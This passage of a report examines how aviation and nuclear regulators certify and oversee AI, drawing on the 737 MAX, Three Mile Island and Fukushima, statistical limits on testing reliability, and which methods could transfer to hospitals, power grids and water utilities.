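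| Generalisation | Checks of performance and robustness, including on data from outside the operating domain | Evidence that the system copes with situations it never met in development |
| Human role | Users understand the system's limits and can intervene safely | For Level 3, a remote supervisor or a separate system that does the supervisor's job |
| Monitoring | Measurable indicators, detection of deviations, records for investigators | Continuing risk assessment, and trial operation in the background to gather data |

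NPA 2025-07 would bar a model from learning while in service. Developers would retrain it offline and release each new version through a controlled change process.

*Generalisation* means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. EASA's earlier guidance asks developers to put a numerical bound on it, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. One of the simplest bounds uses a test on n randomly chosen cases. With 95 percent confidence,

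true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 10,000 test images, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so a network that gets 2 percent of them wrong has a true error rate of at most 3.2 percent. Cutting the margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million images. Other formulas give a smaller margin when errors are rare, but all of them assume that the test images are a fair sample of what the aircraft will meet, so a test set with no snow can't show how well the network performs in snow.

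The blog also describes a proposed credit for AI that makes flying safer. Certification traditionally considers only what happens when a system fails. Under the proposal, a system with a demonstrated overall safety benefit could move down one assurance level, unless its failure would be catastrophic. This could help a warning system that prevents accidents enter service sooner. But the developer would have to estimate the benefit before the system had much experience in service, and an overestimate would weaken the checks on it.

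The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits than EASA does. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that "black box" systems, which people cannot follow, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Taken literally, these conditions would exclude Level 2 and most deep neural networks. EASA would accept a model whose workings nobody can fully trace if the developer specifies where it will operate, tests it there and limits the harm it can do.

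### The FAA starts with individual projects

The FAA has written fewer rules and prefers to learn from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its 2024 roadmap, under which the agency would keep existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate, begin with low-risk uses, and approve models that have finished learning before any that continue to learn in flight. The agency also warns against treating AI like a person, because the people who design it remain accountable.

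The first notable case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests efficient cruising altitudes. The FAA and Collins agreed on how to show compliance with the rules, and the FAA did not relax its requirements for the network. This account has three authors, one of whom works for Collins, so it is partly the applicant's own.

The case is a weak precedent for more critical functions. The network is at level D, where DO-178C does not require developers to trace individual lines of code or measure how much of the code the tests exercise, so the two requirements that don't work for learned models did not apply. The network also replaced a slower conventional algorithm, which presumably gave the company correct answers to test against, whereas a network that reads signs has no such algorithm.

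The FAA is also concerned that ED-324 focuses on the development process and too little on the finished model. The agency wants evidence showing the model's expected error, how sensitive it is to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover every valid input. If the FAA and EASA require different evidence, manufacturers may have to certify the same model twice. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) goes further than the FAA's case-by-case approach, recommending new standards and certification processes specifically for AI.

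### Investigations and confidential reports

Certification depends on predictions about how equipment will fail and how crews will respond. Aviation checks those predictions by investigating accidents and collecting reports of near misses.

Under the international rules, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can take part. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, and courts deal with blame separately. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the agency that certified the aircraft. The NTSB cannot change the rules itself, but it publishes its findings and recommendations. US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although the underlying facts can be used.

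Waiting for accidents to reveal hazards puts lives at risk. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA then set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA has received the reports instead. It removes identifying details before it shares what it learns. The FAA generally may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, and it waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets certain other conditions. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots, controllers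 and mechanics therefore have a personal reason to report, and they can see the results in safety alerts and a monthly newsletter. The programme has received more than two million reports.

Such reports cannot give a failure rate, for the same reasons as reports about medical devices, but they can reveal a hazard that nobody had considered. For AI, investigators also need a record of the system's inputs and outputs, which developers should provide under EASA's guidance. The pilots' association wants legal protection against punitive use of data that pilots generate, which is the same condition that persuaded pilots to report to NASA.

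### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The software involved did not use machine learning, and it did what its specification required.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push the nose up when it is already high. Boeing added a function called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. When a sensor showed the wing at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. On both flights the sensor's reading was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

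DO-178C is meant to ensure that code matches its requirements, and the MCAS code did. The mistake was in the hazard assessment, where Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the tail without reproducing the sensor failure that would cause the movement. On the real flights, the bad reading also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree, so the crews had to interpret several alarms at once. Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail in each activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and had not properly assessed repeated activations.

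Rating the failure as major allowed Boeing to have MCAS use only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the wing's angle on each flight. If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited this design. ED-324 depends on the hazard assessment in the same way. If engineers misjudge a catastrophic failure as major, the function falls to level C, where the draft's limit does not exclude learned models.

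The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. US law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to examine everything and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. But those employees are paid by a company that has deadlines to meet and costs to control. Investigations by Congress and others found that the FAA did not fully understand MCAS, partly because Boeing had not clearly explained how much more powerful the system had become. The FAA also accepted Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

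Reporting failed as well. On the day before the first crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely after switching off the motor that moved the tail. In the maintenance log, they reported the faulty airspeed and altitude readings but left out the continuous stall warning and the switches they had used, so the next crew did not know that switching off the motor had saved the flight.

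After that crash, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing revised the software. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have up to 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The second crash came three months later, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

The revised MCAS compares both sensors and shuts off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about such systems to the FAA, gave the agency more control over the employees who approve designs on its behalf, and ordered it to review its assumptions about how quickly pilots respond.

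## How nuclear safety is argued, and what its regulators ask of AI

A single bad sensor reading could trigger MCAS on the 737 MAX. Nuclear engineers design against single failures, and they also analyse what would happen if several protections failed together. Their hardest problem is finding the causes that could disable several protections at once.

### Layers of protection

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat. If cooling stops for long enough, the fuel melts.

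*Defence in depth* means having several layers of protection, each meant to work if the others fail. In a typical water-cooled reactor, metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel and its pipes hold the tubes and the cooling water, and a containment building surrounds them. Control systems keep temperature and pressure normal. If they fail, a protection system shuts the reactor down and emergency pumps cool it. If the pumps fail too, staff follow procedures to limit the damage, and local authorities can evacuate people.

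*Redundancy* means having more equipment than the job needs, such as two pumps when one is enough. *Diversity* means using equipment that works in different ways, such as one pump driven by electricity and another by steam. Engineers also put pumps in separate rooms so one fire cannot destroy them all.

The company that operates a nuclear plant holds the licence and bears prime responsibility for the plant's safety. It cannot pass this duty to a supplier or the regulator. If it buys an AI tool, it needs staff who know enough to judge the tool. This duty to prevent accidents is separate from channelled liability, the legal rule that makes the operator pay for them.

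### An event tree

*Probabilistic risk assessment* estimates how often accidents will happen and how much harm they will do. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) traces the method to the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The study looked at three stages of an accident: damage to the reactor core, release of radiation from the containment, and harm to people and the environment.

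An *event tree* starts with a fault and branches at each protection, depending on whether it works. Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once in ten years. When it does, the protection system fails to shut down the reactor once in 100,000 times. The plant has two emergency pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails once in 100 demands. If both fail, operators can connect a backup water supply, but one time in ten they are too late.

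If the pumps' failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands. But suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a maintenance mistake that a technician repeats on each. Both then fail together about once in 900 demands, like the water works' checker and protection system, which had the same failure rates. The last two columns of the table show how many times each sequence would happen in a million years of operation.

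| Shutdown | Emergency pumps | Backup supply | Core | Independent pumps | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | At least one works | Not needed | Safe | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| Works | Both fail | Works | Safe | 9 | 97 |
| Works | Both fail | Fails | Damaged | 1 | 11 |
| Fails | – | – | Damaged | 1 | 1 |

The shared causes raise core damage from 2 to 12 cases per million years. A third identical pump would lower the total only to 11, because a cause that disables two would probably disable all three. A steam-driven pump that shares no causes of failure with the others would lower it to about 1, even if it also failed once in 100 demands.

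The tree includes only the failures its authors thought of. Guerra and Khlaaf note that the 1975 study overlooked several causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing equipment, and relied on uncertain data about how often equipment fails.

### Two copies of a model, or a model and a person

Two copies of an unchanging AI model normally give the same answer to the same input. If the model is wrong once in 100 times, both copies are wrong together, so the second copy protects only against a computer breaking down. Models from different developers can also share errors if they were trained on the same records.

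A person is a more diverse check, but only if they have different information from the AI. Suppose an AI and an operator each miss a dangerous condition once in 100 times, and half of those misses come from a faulty water-level gauge that both rely on. They will both miss it about once in 200 times, compared with once in 10,000 if their errors were independent. Adding a second gauge of a different type would remove most of the risk, while adding a second operator who reads the same gauge would help little.

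A fault in one AI product can also affect plants that are otherwise separate. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warn of common-cause failure when several reactor sites use the same AI system.

### Safety cases in Britain and rules in the United States

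A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. British nuclear operators write their own safety cases. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses them and can withhold permission to proceed.

Suppose an operator wants an AI to read ultrasound scans of pipe welds. The main claim of the safety case might be that no crack will go undetected long enough to break a pipe. The argument could be that inspectors check every scan the AI flags and a sample of the rest, and that cracks grow slowly enough for the next inspection to catch any this one misses. The evidence would include tests on welds with known cracks and measurements of how fast cracks grow.

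An assessor should question the second part of that argument. If the AI misses a crack because of its shape, it will probably miss the same crack next time, so the two inspections are not independent.

British law also requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a second water-level gauge costs £300,000 and would prevent expected harm worth £200,000. Leaving it out would not be negligent under Learned Hand's formula, but a British nuclear operator would probably have to install it.

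The NRC is more prescriptive than ONR. Its regulations set detailed requirements, and its regulatory guides describe methods it will accept. An applicant can propose another method but must justify it. This makes decisions more predictable, but rules written for one technology can suit another poorly. For example, Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that US rules on emergency core cooling and metal fracture call for physics-based models. A British operator could in principle argue for a model learned purely from data, though it would have to persuade ONR.

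The two systems overlap, since American applicants also submit long safety analyses and British plants follow many detailed engineering standards. The NRC's new licensing rule for reactors, Part 53, makes the American system less prescriptive. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026), the rule lets designers show that they meet safety standards relevant to their own technology.

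### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down and three emergency pumps started, but closed valves blocked the water from all three for eight minutes. This was a common-cause failure, though it was not what destroyed the core.

A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel went out when the control system signalled the valve to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had actually closed. They also inferred from another gauge that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve, and about half of the core melted. The containment kept most of the radioactive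 material inside.

The operators disabled a working layer of protection because their instruments misled them. An AI adviser with the same readings could have made the same mistake, especially if it had learned from normal operation, when a high gauge reading does mean there is plenty of water.

The industry had already had a warning in 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was at low power, and the operators found the problem in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer then pressed for clearer instructions to operators, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

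### Learning from other plants

US nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. About every two years it sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people work, compares the plant with the best in the industry and gives it a rating. The ratings are confidential, which encourages staff to be frank but means the public can't check them. Company heads see one another's ratings, and a poor one can raise a plant's insurance premium. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded after the Chernobyl accident, runs similar reviews in other countries.

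US plants must also report specified events to the NRC, which publishes most of the reports, and they share others through INPO. Staff at each plant then check whether the same thing could happen there.

AI now helps with this search. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon (2026) announced that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available to plants across North America. It can search INPO's event reports by meaning as well as by keyword, so an engineer asking about a misleading valve light might find a report that used different words. But staff could take an empty search result as evidence that nothing similar has happened. A plant could measure this risk by asking about 100 known events in ordinary language and counting how many the tool finds. The NRC is working with French and German organisations on a method for evaluating similar language tools for regulators, and its part covers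 event reports.

### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The running reactors shut down and the emergency generators started. About 50 minutes later a tsunami of around 14 metres overtopped defences designed for about 6 metres and flooded generators, electrical panels and batteries. Only one of the site's 13 emergency generators kept supplying power, and three reactor cores melted.

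If each of 12 generators failed independently once in 100 demands, all 12 would fail together about once in 10²⁴ demands. That number is meaningless because one wave could disable them all.

Operators again lacked reliable information. Most instruments had no power, so workers connected car batteries to some of them. On the first evening, a gauge at the first reactor indicated that water still covered the fuel when it no longer did. An AI adviser would have had little data, some of it wrong.

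In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the plant's owner, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but managers asked for more study and had built no new defences by 2011. The rule that gave TEPCO prime responsibility for safety was not enough by itself. A regulator also has to be willing to force a reluctant company to act. Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the industry had captured the regulator. Japan replaced it with a more independent agency in 2012.

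WANO's peer reviews did not fill the gap because they concentrated on how people ran their plants. After the accident, WANO expanded the reviews to cover more of a plant's design and its readiness for emergencies.

### What regulators have said about AI

The 2024 paper by the US, UK and Canadian regulators sets out principles but imposes no requirements. It sorts AI uses by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. If an AI helps engineers design a safety system, a mistake could be serious, but they have time to check its output. If an AI controls or protects a reactor, there may be no time to check, so either the AI has to work or a sturdier system has to contain its failure.

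CNSC, ONR and NRC say that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. Analysts therefore have no reliable number for an AI's branch of an event tree. The cautious choice is to assume that the AI always fails and check whether the other layers are enough. In the example above, if an AI replaced the operators who connect the backup supply, this assumption would raise the estimated frequency of core damage from 12 to about 109 cases per million years. The usual US benchmark is 100 for all kinds of accident combined. A plant could avoid the problem by keeping the existing procedure and using the AI only for extra advice.

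The regulators also advise using the simplest technology that will do the job, since engineers can analyse how it fails. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of today's protection circuits and recognise when one misbehaves, which they cannot do with a neural network. The paper suggests using conventional systems to limit an AI's inputs and outputs, much like the checker at the water works.

Even an AI that only plans maintenance can affect the reactor. In one of the paper's examples, an AI recommends less maintenance on the turbine. The turbine then has more unnecessary shutdowns, which shut down the reactor and put more demands on its safety systems. In the event tree, if the plant lost normal cooling twice as often, core damage would also be twice as frequent, even with the same safety equipment.

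The regulators are open to AI. They describe a robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed glovebox so that workers don't have to. The risk that the robot damages the box may be negligible compared with the benefit of exposing workers to less radiation.

In October 2024, a review commissioned by the NRC was published, covering its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The NRC describes these as generally sufficient for AI, with some areas that need clarification. Its website now calls AI "super intelligence", following a presidential order of September 2026. The reviewers found potential gaps in 71 guides. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the largest group of these guides covers periodic testing and monitoring, and is written for work done by a person. Others offer too little guidance on evaluating calculations made by AI.

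Matt Dennis, a data scientist at the NRC, said the regulations were "fairly flexible enough", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). He added that it was harder to verify whether an AI is explainable enough to meet them. Later that year, he presented a working group's comparison of nine options. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists both writing new regulations and changing nothing among the four least preferred. The group favoured guidance suited to each use, such as a handbook for inspectors.

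UK regulators have tested their approach on specific proposals in what they call a regulatory sandbox. The first trial ended in 2023. ONR and Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes its workshops, which were built around a mock safety, security and environment case. One application was a robotic glovebox, and the other used AI to support or challenge claims about whether a structure was sound. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reports that the regulators found little established good practice for judging AI. A second project lasted seven months and covered computer vision and data classification, and ONR published the results in May (ONR, 2026). These trials let regulators and companies work out what evidence a safety case needs before a plant depends on the AI, but they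 do not approve a product for use.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes common safety standards but does not license plants. ONR chairs the IAEA's work on a technical document about the safety and security implications of AI. The IAEA also runs a network of operators, regulators and suppliers that has a working group on AI.

### How plants use AI

Most of the AI that US nuclear plants have bought recently handles documents. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric's Diablo Canyon plant in California announced a system for searching its records. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes it as reportedly the first on-site generative AI at a US nuclear plant. By October 2026, suppliers had offered AI tools for nearly all of the country's 94 reactors, and operators had accepted them for most, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入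 AI*, a Chinese summary of an IEEE Spectrum article.

Some tools are closer to the equipment. In July 2026, Nuclearn (2026) launched a product that combines sensor readings with maintenance records to help engineers diagnose alarms, and said several plants were already using it. The company reports faster responses to alarms, but that doesn't show the diagnoses are right. If the tool wrongly classifies an alarm as a nuisance, engineers could miss a fault until the plant needs that equipment.

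None of these tools controls a reactor. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told IEEE Spectrum that machines should not make decisions that could affect a plant's operation, and that people would stay involved for a very long time. The US government is more ambitious. Idaho National Laboratory plans to demonstrate an autonomous, AI-driven reactor, according to POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*. A laboratory demonstration would still be a long way from an AI controlling a commercial plant.

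AI is also starting to help prepare safety arguments. In a US Department of Energy test, AI turned a safety analysis into a 208-page draft licence application in one day, work that usually takes a team four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. Guerra and Khlaaf object that the purpose of licensing is to reason about why a plant is safe, and that generating the documents does not achieve this. Their objection is stronger when AI supplies the argument than when it reformats an analysis that engineers have already done.

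The NRC plans to use generative AI too. Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* lists uses that include reviewing licence renewals and requests to raise a reactor's power. NRC staff say experts always check the output. But if an applicant and its regulator used similar models, the models could miss the same flaw, and the regulator's review would be less independent than it appears.

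### Is nuclear AI unregulated?

Steve Saunders, a communications analyst, argues in Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* that four US reactors already use AI in live operations without any rules written for it. Two belong to Constellation Energy, which he says uses AI to predict maintenance needs, plan fuel use and monitor core temperatures. Pacific Gas and Electric owns the third, and Purdue University owns the fourth, which is for research and teaching. The NRC told him that its existing rules are sufficient.

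The NRC can say this without contradiction even though it has no rules specific to AI, because a requirement that a safety system work applies whatever software the system contains. "Unregulated" is therefore too strong, though Saunders considers the NRC's position contradictory. But general rules do not tell a plant how much evidence is enough. The NRC's own working group acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers have difficulty telling whether an application is complete.

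A more specific weakness is that US plants can make many changes without asking the NRC first. A plant must assess each change itself and needs permission if, for example, the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions. Nobody can quantify how often an AI component fails, so a plant could find this increase hard to judge, and NRC inspectors check only a sample of the assessments.

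### The dispute over US oversight

The NRC is reducing its inspections while plants adopt these tools. In March 2026 it adopted changes that it expects will cut direct baseline inspection hours at operating plants by 38 percent, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, says the cuts reflect the industry's strong safety record and let inspectors concentrate on the greatest risks. A good record is a reason to drop redundant checks, but plants earned this one when they had more inspections and used little AI.

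The changes carry out a 2024 law and a presidential order of May 2025, which directed the NRC to speed up licensing. The NRC expects to review applications under Part 53 within 18 months. In October 2026 it finished a rule that lets companies reuse safety data from reactors tested by the energy and defence departments. Opponents of that rule included the Union of Concerned Scientists, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Some feared that it would bypass independent civilian review, partly because the data may be secret. The NRC replied that it will still review every application itself and that its safety requirements have not changed.

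Guerra and Khlaaf argue that political pressure to power AI data centres is eroding the NRC's independence. President Trump dismissed one of its five commissioners in June 2025. At a conference in March 2026, Nieh said the NRC remains independent but also defined success as "shovels in the ground", according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC is still a separate agency, unlike Japan's regulator before Fukushima, so the two are only partly comparable.

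Independence also depends on having enough experts to challenge a company's analysis. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC had lost its most senior and experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. The remaining staff will have to judge AI systems using guidance that the NRC says is incomplete.

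## Which aviation and nuclear methods transfer, and which do not

Someone who took one flight a day at 2022's accident rate would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident, according to the National Academies report. Hospitals, grids and water utilities only partly share the advantages that aviation and nuclear power had, so copying aviation's methods may not make them as safe.

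### Five conditions

An aircraft type or a reactor stays much the same for decades, so evidence about it stays valid. Engineers can list most of its hazards because the machine does a limited number of things. A crash or a reactor shutdown is hard to miss, and staff have reasons to report smaller problems. There are few companies, and they can afford specialists. Regulators can also stop operations, as they did when they grounded the 737 MAX.

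| Condition | Medicine | Power grids | Water utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable designs | Partly: devices change slowly, language models and patients do not | Partly: equipment lasts decades, but repairs and switching change the network daily | Mostly |
| Hazards that engineers can list | For narrow tools, but not for chatbots | Mostly: the loss of each component, but not every combination | Mostly: wrong dose, low pressure, contamination |
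| Failures that people notice and report | Often not: a missed diagnosis looks like the disease | Blackouts yes, bad advice that staff rejected no | Often not: nobody may trace an illness to the water |
| Few, well-resourced operators | No: about 6,000 US hospitals | Large transmission operators yes, small local utilities no | No: about 50,000 US community systems, most of them small |
| A regulator that can stop operations | It can stop sales of a device, but rarely closes a hospital | It can impose fines, but cannot switch off the grid | It cannot leave a town without water |

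Large transmission operators come closest to meeting all five conditions. Water utilities have the simplest hazards, but there are far too many of them for nuclear-style peer review. Visiting 50,000 systems every two years would mean about 100 visits every working day.

The last condition is easier to meet than it looks, because a regulator that can order the operator to switch off the AI does not have to stop the service. That works only if the hospital or utility has kept its fallback working and its staff have practised using it. The regulator also has to know that the AI is in use, and New York's utility regulator asked for an inventory only in September 2026.

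### What testing can show

Suppose a tool fails at a true rate of p and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Showing with 95% confidence that a tool fails less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. The factor of 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. If one failure occurs, it takes about 4,700 cases. Showing less than one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with a single copy running continuously.

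Even a good tool can easily fail such a test. A tool that fails on average once in 3,000 cases is three times better than the claimed rate of one in 1,000, but it has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. A tool would need a true failure rate of about one in 28,000 to have a 90 percent chance of completing the test without a failure.

The bound also requires independent trials and, as Tan (2026) points out in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, a fixed configuration. Scoring 100 patients 30 times each does not give 3,000 independent trials. Current sepsis models miss about four cases in ten, and a few hundred cases are enough to measure that. Showing that a model misses fewer than one case in 1,000 would require 3,000 patients with sepsis, which would take the two smallest hospitals at Mass General Brigham more than 13 years, though nobody claims such a low miss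 rate for a sepsis model. The limits of testing matter most for AI that controls equipment, where failures must be very rare.

Software engineers reached this conclusion long before machine learning was common. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take an average of about 1.1 million years to appear with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

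Running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote does not solve the problem, because nobody can show that the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably still reveal no joint failure. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more shared errors than there would be if the programs failed independently. Tan cites a similar result for language models. In a study of more than 350 of them, the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

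Littlewood and Strigini (1993) approached the question differently in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should believe after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so a program with 1,000 clean hours has a 50 percent chance of completing another 1,000. To expect a billion more hours with the same confidence, the observer would have to see a billion clean hours first.

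A developer's good record could give an observer more confidence at the start, but only to a limited extent. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, the same kind of reasoning gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed in the next, so after ten successes there is still a one-in-twelve chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no combination of the available evidence could validate such extreme reliability in complex software.

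Slow systems are a partial exception because a computer can test them faster than they run. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, a test for the same one-in-a-billion target would take about 16 months. A tool that recommends a grid's switching plan for the next day is slow enough to test this way, and so is the AI that sets the chlorine dose every five minutes. At 288 commands a day, the water works would need more than 28 years to collect 3 million clean commands, while a simulator could run that many in three and a half days at a tenth of a second each. But successive commands are not independent, something has to judge whether every simulated answer is right, and the test does not cover faults that the simulator leaves out.

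Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers should measure reliability where they can, because following a standard alone may miss chances to reduce risk. He shows that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case but thinks it is unlikely to be practical in every case. An independent protection system makes measurement practical more often, because the AI then has to meet a much lower reliability target.

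### What an update does to the evidence

Strictly, every change to a model resets the count of failure-free trials to zero. Littlewood and Strigini explain that there is no limit to how much worse a faulty repair can make a program, so confidence in the new version based on its behaviour requires running it for a long time. If a tool handles 1,000 cases a month and is updated monthly, the current version's record can never establish a failure rate below about 3 in 1,000.

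Fixing faults as they appear also improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

Developers can recover some evidence by running the new version on stored cases. This works well for a model that reads scans, since both versions can read the same scan. It works less well for a model that controls a plant, because its commands change what the plant does next. The stored cases also lose their value if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes them.

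All of this assumes someone knows an update has happened. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many products rely on another company's language model, which may change without notice. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of a leading AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

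### Six methods

*Graded assurance levels* transfer most easily. The FDA already assigns each medical device a risk class, but the risk also depends on how a hospital uses the device. A sepsis score is less dangerous when it sends a nurse to the bedside than when it orders antibiotics automatically. Industrial engineers grade by function instead. In the National Academies report's examples, traffic lights might need the lowest of four safety integrity levels and an airliner's flight controls the highest. For AI, regulators would have to publish the levels and the evidence each requires. They would also need staff to check the developer's rating, since underrating a hazard weakens every later requirement, as it did on the 737 MAX. Developers would pay for the evidence and could fund the checking through fees, as they already do for FDA reviews.

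Safety cases suit hospitals because they cover a tool in a particular setting. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) argues that developers should produce direct evidence that their software is dependable, because this is more credible than a claim based on how it was developed. In England, two NHS standards already require safety cases for health software, one from the manufacturer and another from the organisation that deploys the product. The main drawback is the skilled time they take. A hospital that has 30 AI tools and spends 15 working days on each needs about two full-time specialists. The developer should therefore write and pay for the general part, and the hospital should cover its own threshold, staffing and fallback. Small water utilities with a common plant design could share one safety case, but a state agency or trade association would have to fund it.

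*Incident reporting* transfers only in part, because staff cannot report an error that they never noticed. Setting up a confidential channel is the easier part, since a 2005 US law already protects reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations. But there are many such organisations, and each might receive only one report of an unusual AI fault, so a national programme would have to combine the reports and send warnings back to hospitals. The FAA pays NASA to do this for aviation, so public funding would be the obvious choice. NERC, which writes the grid's reliability standards, already collects accounts of grid disturbances and could add a question about whether an AI tool was involved.

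Hospitals can find many of a model's unnoticed errors by searching their own records. A monthly search for patients who had sepsis but received no alert would list the cases the model missed, whether or not anyone complained. Aviation has no equally simple way to find mistakes that did no visible harm. The hospital would pay for the search, and developers could build it into the product.

England has also tried *independent investigation* in health care. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which borrowed its approach from air accident investigators, studies patterns of harm without assigning blame and can protect what staff tell it. In 2025 a government-commissioned review recommended moving it into the regulator that inspects hospitals, which would make it harder for the body to criticise that regulator. The United States has no equivalent for hospitals. Its federal energy regulators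 investigate large blackouts, but they can fine the companies involved, which gives those companies a reason to be guarded about what they disclose.

A body that investigates AI failures would need the legal power to obtain logs and old model versions from developers, and developers would have to keep them. Aviation has few accidents, but hospitals have a constant flow of deaths to which an AI tool might have contributed. The body could not examine them all, so it would have to choose those that seem to share a cause. Public funding is the best way to keep it independent, though a levy on developers would also work if they had no say in which cases it examined.

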